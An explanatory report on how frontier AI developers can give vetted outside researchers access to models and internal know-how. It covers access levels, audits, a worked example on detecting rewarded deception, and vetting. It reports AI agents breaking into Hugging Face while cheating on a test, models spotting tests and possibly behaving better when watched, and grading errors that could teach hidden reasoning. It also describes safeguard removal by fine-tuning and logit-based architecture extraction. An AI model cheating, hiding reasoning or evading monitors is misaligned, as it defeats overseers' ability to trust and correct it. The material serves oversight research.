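# Vetted access for outside researchers to sensitive AI know-how

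## What is guarded, and what vetted access is for

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They keep secret much of how they build their systems and some of what they learn about how the systems behave. Vetted access lets selected outsiders see part of that material under stated conditions. These outsiders may be university scientists, nonprofit evaluators or government specialists. Whoever runs the scheme checks each person first, decides what they may see and where, and usually keeps some say over what they publish.

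Governments have long handled nuclear and intelligence secrets this way, but the practice is new in AI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access close to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged weaker than what its chief executive had pledged. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it lets evaluators in because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An outsider usually can't tell which of these two reasons explains a given omission.

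### Know-how and weights

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Know-how is what a developer's staff understand and record about making and handling such models, including methods, training recipes, code, experimental results and internal findings.

Sensitive AI know-how includes training recipes, which are the steps, settings and data choices that produce a capable model. One ingredient is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider what a thief would have gained by obtaining this technique before its inventors made it public. The thief would have had no model to run, but every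 language model they trained from then on would have been much more usable.

The value of a negative experimental result, a record that some approach failed, is easy to forget because the finished model doesn't show it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and ablation experiments (trials that remove one component to see what it contributed). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this with an analysts' estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total hardware spending. The hardware serves many projects, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that the final run is a small part of the cost and that a rival who knew which experiments to skip could avoid some of the rest.

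The last example is an internal finding about a model's behaviour. In 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. What staff learn from investigating such an episode, such as which training conditions encouraged the cheating or whether anyone's monitoring caught it, is also know-how. It may not help anyone build a stronger model, but it could be the most useful information inside the company for judging whether the developer has its systems under control.

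RAND's term, "algorithmic insight", is narrower than know-how as defined here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. That plainly covers the recipe. It probably also covers the negative result, since they include whatever could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress. The definition doesn't mention findings about misbehaviour.

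Vetted access is difficult because the findings about behaviour that outside assessors should see can't be cleanly separated from the recipes that should stay protected. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing a person with knowledge of past dealings between developers and evaluators, that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face case, for example, explaining why agents cheated may require describing how the company trained them.

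### Why know-how is hard to lock up

A company can more or less lock up its model weights. An earlier RAND report, from 2024, set out five levels of security for weights. Even at the second level, the company keeps them only on servers and never on laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack.

No such rule is available for know-how. Researchers keep code on their own machines, write documents, send messages, give talks and remember things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe can exist as code, as documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so a spy can copy the code, steal the document or get someone talking. They consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Valuable secrets can also be easy to steal. Participants in their workshop observed that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most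 current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The workshop, held in San Francisco in May 2025, drew on 20 experts in security and AI research. It produced a catalogue of 44 ways of stealing insights, six of them specific to insights rather than weights, including coaxing information out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants ranked human intelligence, meaning recruiting people and getting information from them, as the leading threat. These are expert ratings, not counts of actual thefts, so they are evidence of what practitioners worry about. Even so, the experts are unlikely to be badly wrong about the basic point.

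The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the know-how so that each person holds only a part. At the highest of the five levels, staff who handle certain insights have government clearance or an equivalent and work in rooms cut off from outside networks, and nobody belongs to two of the most secret compartments at once.

Outside scrutiny makes secrets harder to protect, because every outsider a company admits is one more person who knows them. Worse, an assessor who has to judge the developer as a whole needs to see across compartments, which the strictest arrangement forbids even to employees. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should share and which they should protect, so a designer can learn from its report roughly what protection requires, but not whether it is worthwhile.

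### The two costs

Physicists had a similar dispute over secrecy in 1939, when Leo Szilard and others wanted colleagues to hold back results on nuclear fission in case Nazi Germany used them to build a bomb first. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy had no place in physics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retells the story in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argues forcefully for keeping AI know-how secret.

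Aschenbrenner's argument rests on how fast methods improve, since better methods let a developer get the same performance from less computing. By RAND's figure, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Aschenbrenner estimates that stealing several years of such gains would in effect give a rival state a computing cluster ten or more times the size of its own. The theft also shortens the leading country's lead. A country that is one or two years ahead has time to slow down and make its systems safe, but one that is only a month or two ahead does not. So on this view leaks endanger everyone, including people who don't care which country wins.

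Small groups are a separate worry, because some methods applied after the main training are cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that individuals or small teams could use them to make public models more capable without paying for full training.

The case for secrecy seems strongest for specific, dangerous techniques and for short leads that safety work really would use. It is weaker as a blanket rule. A stolen recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they could sell it on. Other researchers may make the same discovery within weeks, or only after years. RAND considers it highly contested whether the spread of general improvements does society more harm than good. Aschenbrenner's multiples are his own estimates, made to support a call for urgent action.

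*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the problem with closing AI development to outsiders. When a company uses its best systems to speed up its own research, choices that no outsider can examine determine which products the public later gets, and when. Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do, so "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel."

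Secrecy also concentrates power. A company that alone holds a system able to automate AI research can get far ahead of everyone else, and the people who might object don't know it is happening. Aschenbrenner's remedy would make this worse. He thinks perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, and that the company could vet, separate and closely monitor them. That might well keep the secret, but only those few dozen could notice a mistake, and their employer would have reasons to keep them quiet.

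Vetted access tries to reduce both the risk of leaks and the loss of outside checking. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends high-level or redacted summaries for the public and sensitive detail for trusted third parties and regulators. The case for this is that the risk of a leak grows with each person admitted, while the first few competent and independent readers probably do a large share of the checking. There is a little evidence for the second point. The paper reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, though this is one case, and the company had invited him in.

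Adding a few vetted outsiders still leaves sensitive know-how with only a few people, so vetted access does much more to catch errors than to distribute power. If the outsiders can't publish, it may do very little to distribute power.

### What insiders can see and outsiders can't

Part of the gap is in the use of models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, calls the difference between what staff and outside safety researchers can run the "model access gap", and gives five causes. The company may never release its best model, or may release it months after staff start using it. Refusals and other safeguards may apply to outsiders but not staff. Prices and usage limits may keep outsiders from running the model at the same scale. Staff may be able to train the model further for their own tasks while outsiders can't. According to the post, the most powerful internal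 models were not for sale to the public in late June 2026.

The same delay matters more when progress is faster. The post uses numbers from a published forecast to describe a scenario in early 2029 where an internal system makes software research 84 times faster, while outsiders with a three-month-old model get a ninefold speed-up. The author expects these figures to overstate the gap, and they are subject to all the forecast's uncertainties, but the direction of the effect is much less uncertain.

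The rest of the gap is information that researchers can't get by subscribing to the model. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long internal models run without anyone steering them, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool the company's own monitors. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a description of how the developer has used a model. Neither specifies in detail what a developer must disclose about that use.

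There are reasons to expect the gap to widen. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, note that the models behind the major chatbots already spend months inside the company before release, and ask why a company would hand rivals a tool that speeds up research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer about models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models in-house, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, some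 of them recommended by other participants, so the proportions deserve less weight than the reasons interviewees gave. Those who expected secrecy most often mentioned competitive advantage and scarce computing power. Those who expected release said that a company that must raise billions every year has to show investors revenue.

One interviewee described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model, keeps it in-house, and sells cheaper models trained on its outputs. Outsiders testing the product would then be testing a different system from the one the company uses internally.

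Governments can widen the gap as well. In June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to limit a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Executive Order 14409, signed the same month, lets federal agencies test powerful models under a voluntary scheme for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. A model that its developer never plans to release could therefore escape review. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants the rule to cover any sufficiently capable system at any stage of development.

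Testing only the finished product can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is seeking the role of embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

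### The kinds of scheme, and what each must settle

Designers have a handful of models to draw on:

- Structured access lets outsiders use a model through a controlled interface that permits some operations and blocks others.
- Security clearances rest on a government's formal finding that a person may see classified information up to a given level.
- Secure rooms and enclaves keep the material in one physical or computing environment, and the researcher comes to it.
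- Embedded assessors work inside the company, where, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the role, they can watch models take shape in training and speak directly to employees.
- National research resources are publicly funded pools of computing, data and models that academics apply to use.
- Advisory bodies, of which the American group JASON is the best known, bring cleared scientists together to answer technical questions for a government.

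Anyone setting up vetted access has to decide what to show, whom to admit, where they will work and what they may publish. Suppose an outsider has to check whether a developer's monitoring covers every AI agent running inside the company. She needs the monitoring code, a sample of logs and a list of the agents, but perhaps not the training recipe. She has to be skilled enough to spot a gap and have no stake in the company. Because the logs may hold confidential material, she'll probably work on company hardware. In her published report, she has to disclose any gap without explaining how to exploit it.

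The answers constrain one another, and the right balance depends on the material. A locked room works well for weights or a large set of logs, because nobody can memorise them, but it does much less for a compact idea that a visitor can remember. Protecting such an idea depends almost entirely on the choice of visitor and the rules on what she may say later. Those rules also determine whether the public learns anything from her visit. The amount shown varies widely too. Even METR's team at Anthropic, which has the broadest access the company has given an evaluator, can't see model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

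## Matching access to the question

How much to show an outside researcher depends on what she has to find out. To check whether a chatbot on sale will explain how to make a nerve agent, she needs an account and permission to ask dangerous questions. To check whether a thief could get the explanation out of a stolen copy, she needs a version without safeguards, and probably the ability to train it further. She can do both without learning how the company built the model. That is harder if she has to explain why the model began lying to users after an update, because the answer is probably in the training records.

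The first step is to settle the question, and the second is to grant the least access that can answer it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) applies this rule even to the researchers a company trusts most. One reason to be strict is that access makes copying easier. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, if money were no object, an auditor with stronger access would come closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

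### What each kind of access allows, and what it gives away

With query access, which specialists call black-box access, an outsider sends inputs and reads outputs. She can run standard tests and try to talk the model out of its refusals. A company can also let her query versions that the public never gets, such as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, or a "helpful-only" version that the company hasn't trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as black-box access, along with access to the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Querying reveals little about how the company built the model, though a rival can cheaply improve its own model by training it on a better model's answers.

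A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, converts the scores to probabilities and picks one token. Ordinary users see only the chosen token. An evaluator who can also see the probabilities can measure rare behaviour with far fewer queries. Suppose a model picks a forbidden word once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the output needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the word even once, but one who sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single query. Seeing the probabilities helps much less when the behaviour can be worded in thousands of different ways.

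Probabilities can also reveal a model's architecture. In its last step, the model multiplies a fixed-length internal list of numbers by a large table to get one score per token. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries. Someone who collects enough full sets of scores can count those ways and learn the length of the list, which is the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack along these lines by Nicholas Carlini and others.

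Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on one's own examples, helps show what the model could do without its safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models with a small number of harmful examples. A company can permit fine-tuning without revealing how it built the original model. The bigger worry is that the outsider ends up with a tested method for removing the safeguards that an attacker would want.

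Deeper access includes the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and gradients measure how a small change in each number would change the result. Researchers can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that break the model, and they can sometimes get evidence from activations that they couldn't get by querying. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. Querying can only produce examples of flattery or its absence. If a classifier trained on the activations can't distinguish users who have claimed to be liberal from those who have claimed to be conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

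Access to a model's internal states can let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent this. Sharing a small subset of the weights does little harm, but the products of weights and activations may be enough to recover the parameters, even though they look like harmless intermediate results. They want a process in which a company can contest a particular request and someone else decides.

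The remaining kind of access is to information about how the company made and used the model, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: training data, code, settings, documentation and the results of internal tests. It also includes help from staff. Such access saves outsiders effort, since developers may have spent months finding settings that work, and it helps them identify what the company didn't test. Audits of widely used training datasets have found child-abuse material that nobody had noticed. But this material is largely the sensitive know-how itself, so disclosing it carries the most risk.

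These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale. In Casper and colleagues' classification, even full access to a model's internals permits none of the checks that rely on data, method or source code. A company could share all of a model's weights and still hide why the model behaves as it does. It could also open its training records to someone who has no access to the model. The least access that answers a question may therefore include detailed records and little access to the model, or the reverse.

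### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager wanted to know what minimum access meant in practice. In April 2023 they collected safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and added relevant papers that cited them, for a total of 66. For each paper, they recorded which model the researchers had studied and what the researchers could do with it. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

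Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models the researchers had internal access to. Academics wrote 18 papers, ten using openly downloadable models and five using models behind a commercial interface. None of the 19 papers on alignment (getting models to do what users want) used a commercial interface, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning.

Papers show what access researchers had, which may be quite different from what they needed, so the interviews are probably better evidence of need. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined whether they did a project. Eight complained about missing information. In one published case, an author explained a model's behaviour by assuming its developer had trained it with human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that this was wrong.

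The researchers' requests were fairly modest. They wanted to know which model they were using and how the developer had trained it, see its logits, choose the sampling method, and fine-tune it. They also wanted old versions to stay available so that others could repeat their results, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research interface with these features and open the more sensitive ones only to trusted people. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internals produce its behaviour, needed far more, including the ability to inspect and change the weights. Evaluators needed the least, and many could manage with querying, although Bucknall and Trager doubted querying would remain enough.

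The list draws on only twelve interviews and is dated. It omits chains of thought, which evaluators now value. A later forum post, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, records how little access companies had given. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning on some models, including GPT-4 for a few academics. Anthropic had given no fine-tuning or deep access except to one researcher, and the post lists "Nothing" for Microsoft and xAI.

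### Why querying isn't enough for an audit

In 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and argue nearly the opposite.

A tester who can only query a model can find failures but can't prove there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. What she finds also depends on which inputs she thinks of, and a developer who knows her tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. She can't examine the filters separately from the model, so she may not know which of them stopped a harmful answer. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

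Casper and colleagues add that testers with access to a model's internals have better tools. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the internals of open models, before trying them on the two closed models.

This is a good case against treating query results as proof of safety, but the case for access to internals is less settled. Casper and colleagues concede that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive and that human-written prompts are among the most effective. Interpretability was also immature. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly sure that no current approach could support confident claims about safety. The arguments for fine-tuning and for information about training depend much less on new science.

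Querying is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum access any auditor should have, because outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system being audited and the auditor can keep trying new inputs.

### Three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities

The EU's code of practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

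| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Querying, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and chains of thought, with filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions), the company's assertions about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
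| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, probabilities, filter responses | How the company ran its tests, how it configures tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, safety training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

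Outside evaluators have had less time with models than even AL1 calls for. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, they had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today, but as of January 2026 knew of no outside evaluator who had tried working with a closed model's internals, as AL3 allows.

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces errors in both directions. A false negative is a dangerous capability that evaluators miss. Fine-tuning a model or working with its activations can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't, and the company's own results can expose blind spots in its testing. A false positive is a capability that evaluators overstate. With more time and context, evaluators can repeat a surprising result, fix a faulty test and avoid reporting a fluke. This should appeal to companies, since an exaggerated finding could delay a release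 needlessly. Charnock and colleagues reason from how testing works and don't estimate error rates. The experiments they cite on model internals used open models, but still give the claim about false negatives more support than the claim about false positives.

They also suggest that a company worried about its know-how can give deeper access to the model instead of detailed information, and that one without time for a long evaluation can offer probabilities, which give firmer results from fewer samples. But they warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by querying the model, even with the whole training dataset.

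### How sure the answer has to be

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for broader access because its auditors would judge whether a company as a whole manages its risks. They would examine model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power and minutes of decisions, and they would interview staff. The access would be in proportion to the risk and to the confidence the public needs.

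Brundage and colleagues describe that confidence with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion, unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels (ALs), which describe the access an outsider gets. At AAL-1 an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly querying it, and largely takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 she spends months, sees samples of training logs and some training data, interviews staff from several departments and repeats some of the company's tests. At AAL-3 she has years and can examine anything. AAL-4 is for cases such as a treaty between rival states, where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.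 They roughly estimate costs from $300,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level.

Two outsiders with the same question may need very different access if one of them has to allow for the possibility that the company is lying. The scheme's designers therefore have to decide how much to trust the company before they can work out the least access that would answer the question.

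### A worked example: did a training run reward deception?

In a large reinforcement-learning run, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The outside researcher has to find out whether that process rewarded deception. METR has already done this kind of work, assessing OpenAI's largest training run.

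She first needs a definition of deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) has a longer list that includes lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing approaches that are less likely to get caught. The run rewarded deception if, on similar tasks, deceptive attempts scored higher on average than honest ones. Even a tiny difference could matter if the run was long enough.

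| Evidence | What it can show | How much of the recipe it reveals | Less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Whether deception grew during the run | Little through querying, a great deal if she holds the weights | Querying a few checkpoints on the company's servers |
| Transcripts with scores | Whether deceptive attempts scored higher | Much: the tasks, and how the model learned to solve them | A random sample that she picks, with task details masked, or only the counts |
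| Grading code and instructions | What the grader could see and what it rewarded | Most: the design of rewards is central to the recipe | Scores for pairs of test transcripts that differ only in one lie |
| Size of the run | Whether a small bias could add up | A commercially sensitive figure | A comparison with a published experiment |
| Researchers' accounts | Problems that nobody wrote down | Unpredictable | Written answers to set questions, signed by the company |

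Checkpoints are the natural place to start, because the outsider can learn a lot from them without seeing any training method. Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI run that included no safety training. The model explicitly reasoned about being tested in 2.0% of samples at the early checkpoint and 20.6% at the late one. Apollo also found that OpenAI's o3 model takes fewer covert actions when it reasons this way. A later checkpoint that looks more honest may therefore only have become better at spotting tests, so the outsider can't rule out problems with the run from behaviour alone.

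Transcripts give an outside researcher better evidence about the scores. In some published by OpenAI, a model explicitly works out which answer will earn the highest reward. But reading them takes judgement, because the model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. If the company masks the tasks, the researcher may no longer be able to tell whether a statement was false. Sharing only counts is safer for the company, provided that the researcher writes the classifier that produces them. Privacy-preserving computation might eventually let the researcher run the classifier without seeing the transcripts.

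Of the options in the table, paired transcripts probably reveal the most for the least access. A researcher writes two versions of an attempt, one honest and one with a lie, and the company returns the grader's scores. If the lie scores higher on many pairs, she learns that the grader rewards lying without reading its instructions. She can't find every fault this way. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for several Anthropic models. An error like that is in the code that feeds the grader, so test pairs that skip the code would miss it.

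OpenAI accidentally let its graders see chains of thought during part of the training of several models, which could teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. OpenAI investigated, concluded that serious harm was unlikely and sent a draft to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* shows how much an outsider can assess from a company's written account and some conversations with its staff.

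The reviewer's main difficulty was that OpenAI withheld the size of the run as commercially sensitive. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for one model, and the published evidence couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed about 1% of those scores. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, training pressure on the reasoning could have affected up to 1.5 billion of them. That is plausibly more than in almost any published study of how fast such training does damage.

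In place of the missing number, OpenAI said that all but one of its experiments had applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had. The reviewer found this compelling for the habits OpenAI had tested, but not for rarer ones, such as a model occasionally mentioning a wish for power. He suggested that OpenAI could also share the average change in score when the grader sees the reasoning, divided by the overall spread of scores. That ratio would reveal almost nothing about the recipe.

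In the end he mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused him. OpenAI also added answers to his most important questions. But he wrote that the post was "absolutely not convincing" if he assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure readers. A written account was enough for someone prepared to trust the company, but a sceptic would need at least the transcripts and the grader's scores.

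### When outsiders don't know what to ask

Least access assumes that someone can state the question, but the most worrying facts about a training run may be ones no outsider has thought of. OpenAI discovered the problem with its graders only after it built a system to scan past runs for it. An outsider testing for dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to ask which text the graders could see. Access also shapes the questions people ask. Some of the academics Bucknall and Trager interviewed had settled for projects their access allowed, so a scheme that waits for well-defined proposals will tend to receive ones that fit what it already offers.

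Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting mistakes as abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses the part she examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. For example, she might find the main product well controlled and never hear of an internal tool with much broader permissions. They note that auditors can easily end up examining whatever is simplest to read.

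The objection is right about fixed, one-off grants. METR planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, then went back twice because the first data had gaps. A scheme can work better if the outside researcher may revise her question as she learns more. One way is to first show her only a catalogue of the training runs above a certain size, the graders, the known incidents and the internal tests. That would reveal some of the recipe, but much less than the files would. She could then choose items at random as well as ones that look odd, and ask staff what she has missed. Brundage and colleagues want quick mediation when a company objects to a request. If the company refuses without good reason, they want the auditor to infer that the withheld information is unfavourable, as auditors do in other fields.

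Some outsiders are trying to find out whether anything is going wrong that nobody has noticed. Answering that question requires very broad access, which is a good reason to have embedded assessors as well as narrow specialists.

The catalogue's weakness is that the company compiles it. After its first assessment of several companies, METR called in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for clearer standards on what companies should tell assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the catalogue against records of how the company used its computing power, since a large unlisted run would show up as computing power the catalogue doesn't account for. They admit that this is technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to rely on what the company tells them.

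## Who does the vetting, and on what grounds

Once the designers of a scheme know what an outside researcher needs to see, someone has to decide whether to give her access. That person will want to know whether she is who she claims to be and can do the work, and whether she might pass the material on or has a stake in the result. No single body is good at finding out all of this. An intelligence service may discover that she owes money to a foreign businessman but can't tell whether she understands a training log. Her former colleagues know how good she is but probably don't know about her debts.

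### How much vetting can achieve

How strict vetting should be depends on how much risk outside researchers add and how well checks identify the dangerous ones. Reliable figures for either are scarce, so the calculations here are illustrative.

Suppose 2,000 employees know a secret and the company shares it with 20 outsiders. If everyone is equally likely to leak, and leaks are rare, the outsiders raise the total risk by 20 in 2,000, or 1%. If each outsider is ten times as likely to leak as an employee, they add as much risk as 200 employees, or 10%. A company that trusts 2,000 of its own staff with something would therefore struggle to justify refusing a few vetted outsiders because of leaks alone. But if only 50 employees know a particular training recipe, the same 20 outsiders raise the risk by 40%, or by 400% if they are ten times as likely to leak, so vetting matters most for the material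 that the fewest employees know.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for access and two of them intend to steal what they see. A check catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.6 of the two thieves and about 50 of the 998 honest applicants. Refusing everyone flagged reduces the share of thieves from 1 in 500 among applicants to about 1 in 2,400 among those who pass, but it also turns away about 30 honest people for each thief.

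It's better to treat a flag as a reason to look again. A second, independent check of the same quality, applied only to the 52 people flagged, would leave about four still flagged, a third of them thieves. It would also let more thieves through, since each now has two chances to pass. The checks have to be independent because if both count relatives abroad as a warning sign, they'll mostly flag the same people.

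### Companies, evaluators and peers as vetters

Five kinds of body could run these checks, and each has its own reasons to refuse people.

| Vetter | What it can check | Whom it tends to exclude | What it gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Professional record, research plan, past use of its models, ties to rivals | Critics, strangers, people whose topics don't interest it | Less scrutiny and fewer leaks |
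| The evaluator's own organisation | Skill, judgement and conduct over years | People outside its circle | Good relations with the developers it depends on |
| A government clearance office | Police, financial and intelligence records, foreign ties | Non-citizens, people with close ties abroad, anyone without a sponsor | Protection from blame for a leak |
| An intermediary set up by law | Affiliation, funding, data security, fit with the law's purpose | Journalists, campaigners, institutions without legal support | Less work, and less risk of a lawsuit from the company |
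| A body of peers | Competence and scientific merit | Newcomers and people with unfashionable methods | Less competition for its own members |

Companies currently do most of the choosing. This has advantages, because they know which details are sensitive and suffer the loss if someone leaks them. But *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation-supported survey of six developers, argues that the same control lets a company favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. OpenAI conceded that the experts it had picked to probe GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely. Its programme of free credits for researchers took four to six weeks to process an application and did not reply to people it rejected.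 None of this proves that companies turn away critics, but the selection processes are so opaque that outsiders could hardly prove it.

Social media provides better evidence of what a company does when it has to vet people it might prefer to keep out. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms to let researchers study data that is already public on the platform, and each platform checks its own applicants. The European Commission (2025) lists only a few conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what they need to study certain risks.

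Researchers who applied to X, formerly Twitter, for data access have shared their correspondence in a public tracker. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, reports that none of the applicants in the tracker got direct access. X either rejected them or sent apparently pre-written questions, and in several cases it replied to their answers with more questions. People with a grievance may be more likely to share their emails, but the European Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for making access to public data unduly difficult.

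In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's promise to vet researchers faster, charge them nothing and stop excluding eligible ones "in error". The Board for Digital Services, an EU body that helps coordinate enforcement, had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X had a legal duty to give access to the data, which was public, whereas an AI developer deciding who may see its secrets usually has no such duty and risks losing much more.

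A company can instead leave the choice to the evaluator's organisation, which has seen its staff work and can judge their skill and discretion better than a questionnaire can. One proposal that Harrington and Vermeulen describe would give several organisations their own keys to a model. Each would decide who in its network could use its key and would answer for any misuse, which would give it a good reason to choose carefully. But an organisation that depends on developers for invitations may leave out staff who ask awkward questions, and it cannot check for foreign intelligence ties. The company can still keep a say, as OpenAI did in its 2026 agreements by retaining the right to approve assessors' staff.

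A board of peers would choose applicants on scientific merit. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed such a board in 2022. Researchers would submit their goals, an ethics statement and the access they wanted. The board would recommend proposals to the developer, which would make the final decision. Peers can tell a serious project from a vague one, but in a small field they are also the applicant's rivals. A group that picks its own members, as JASON does, may also keep picking people like its current members.

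### How a security clearance works

Governments can look into loyalties more deeply than any of these bodies. The American process has five stages.

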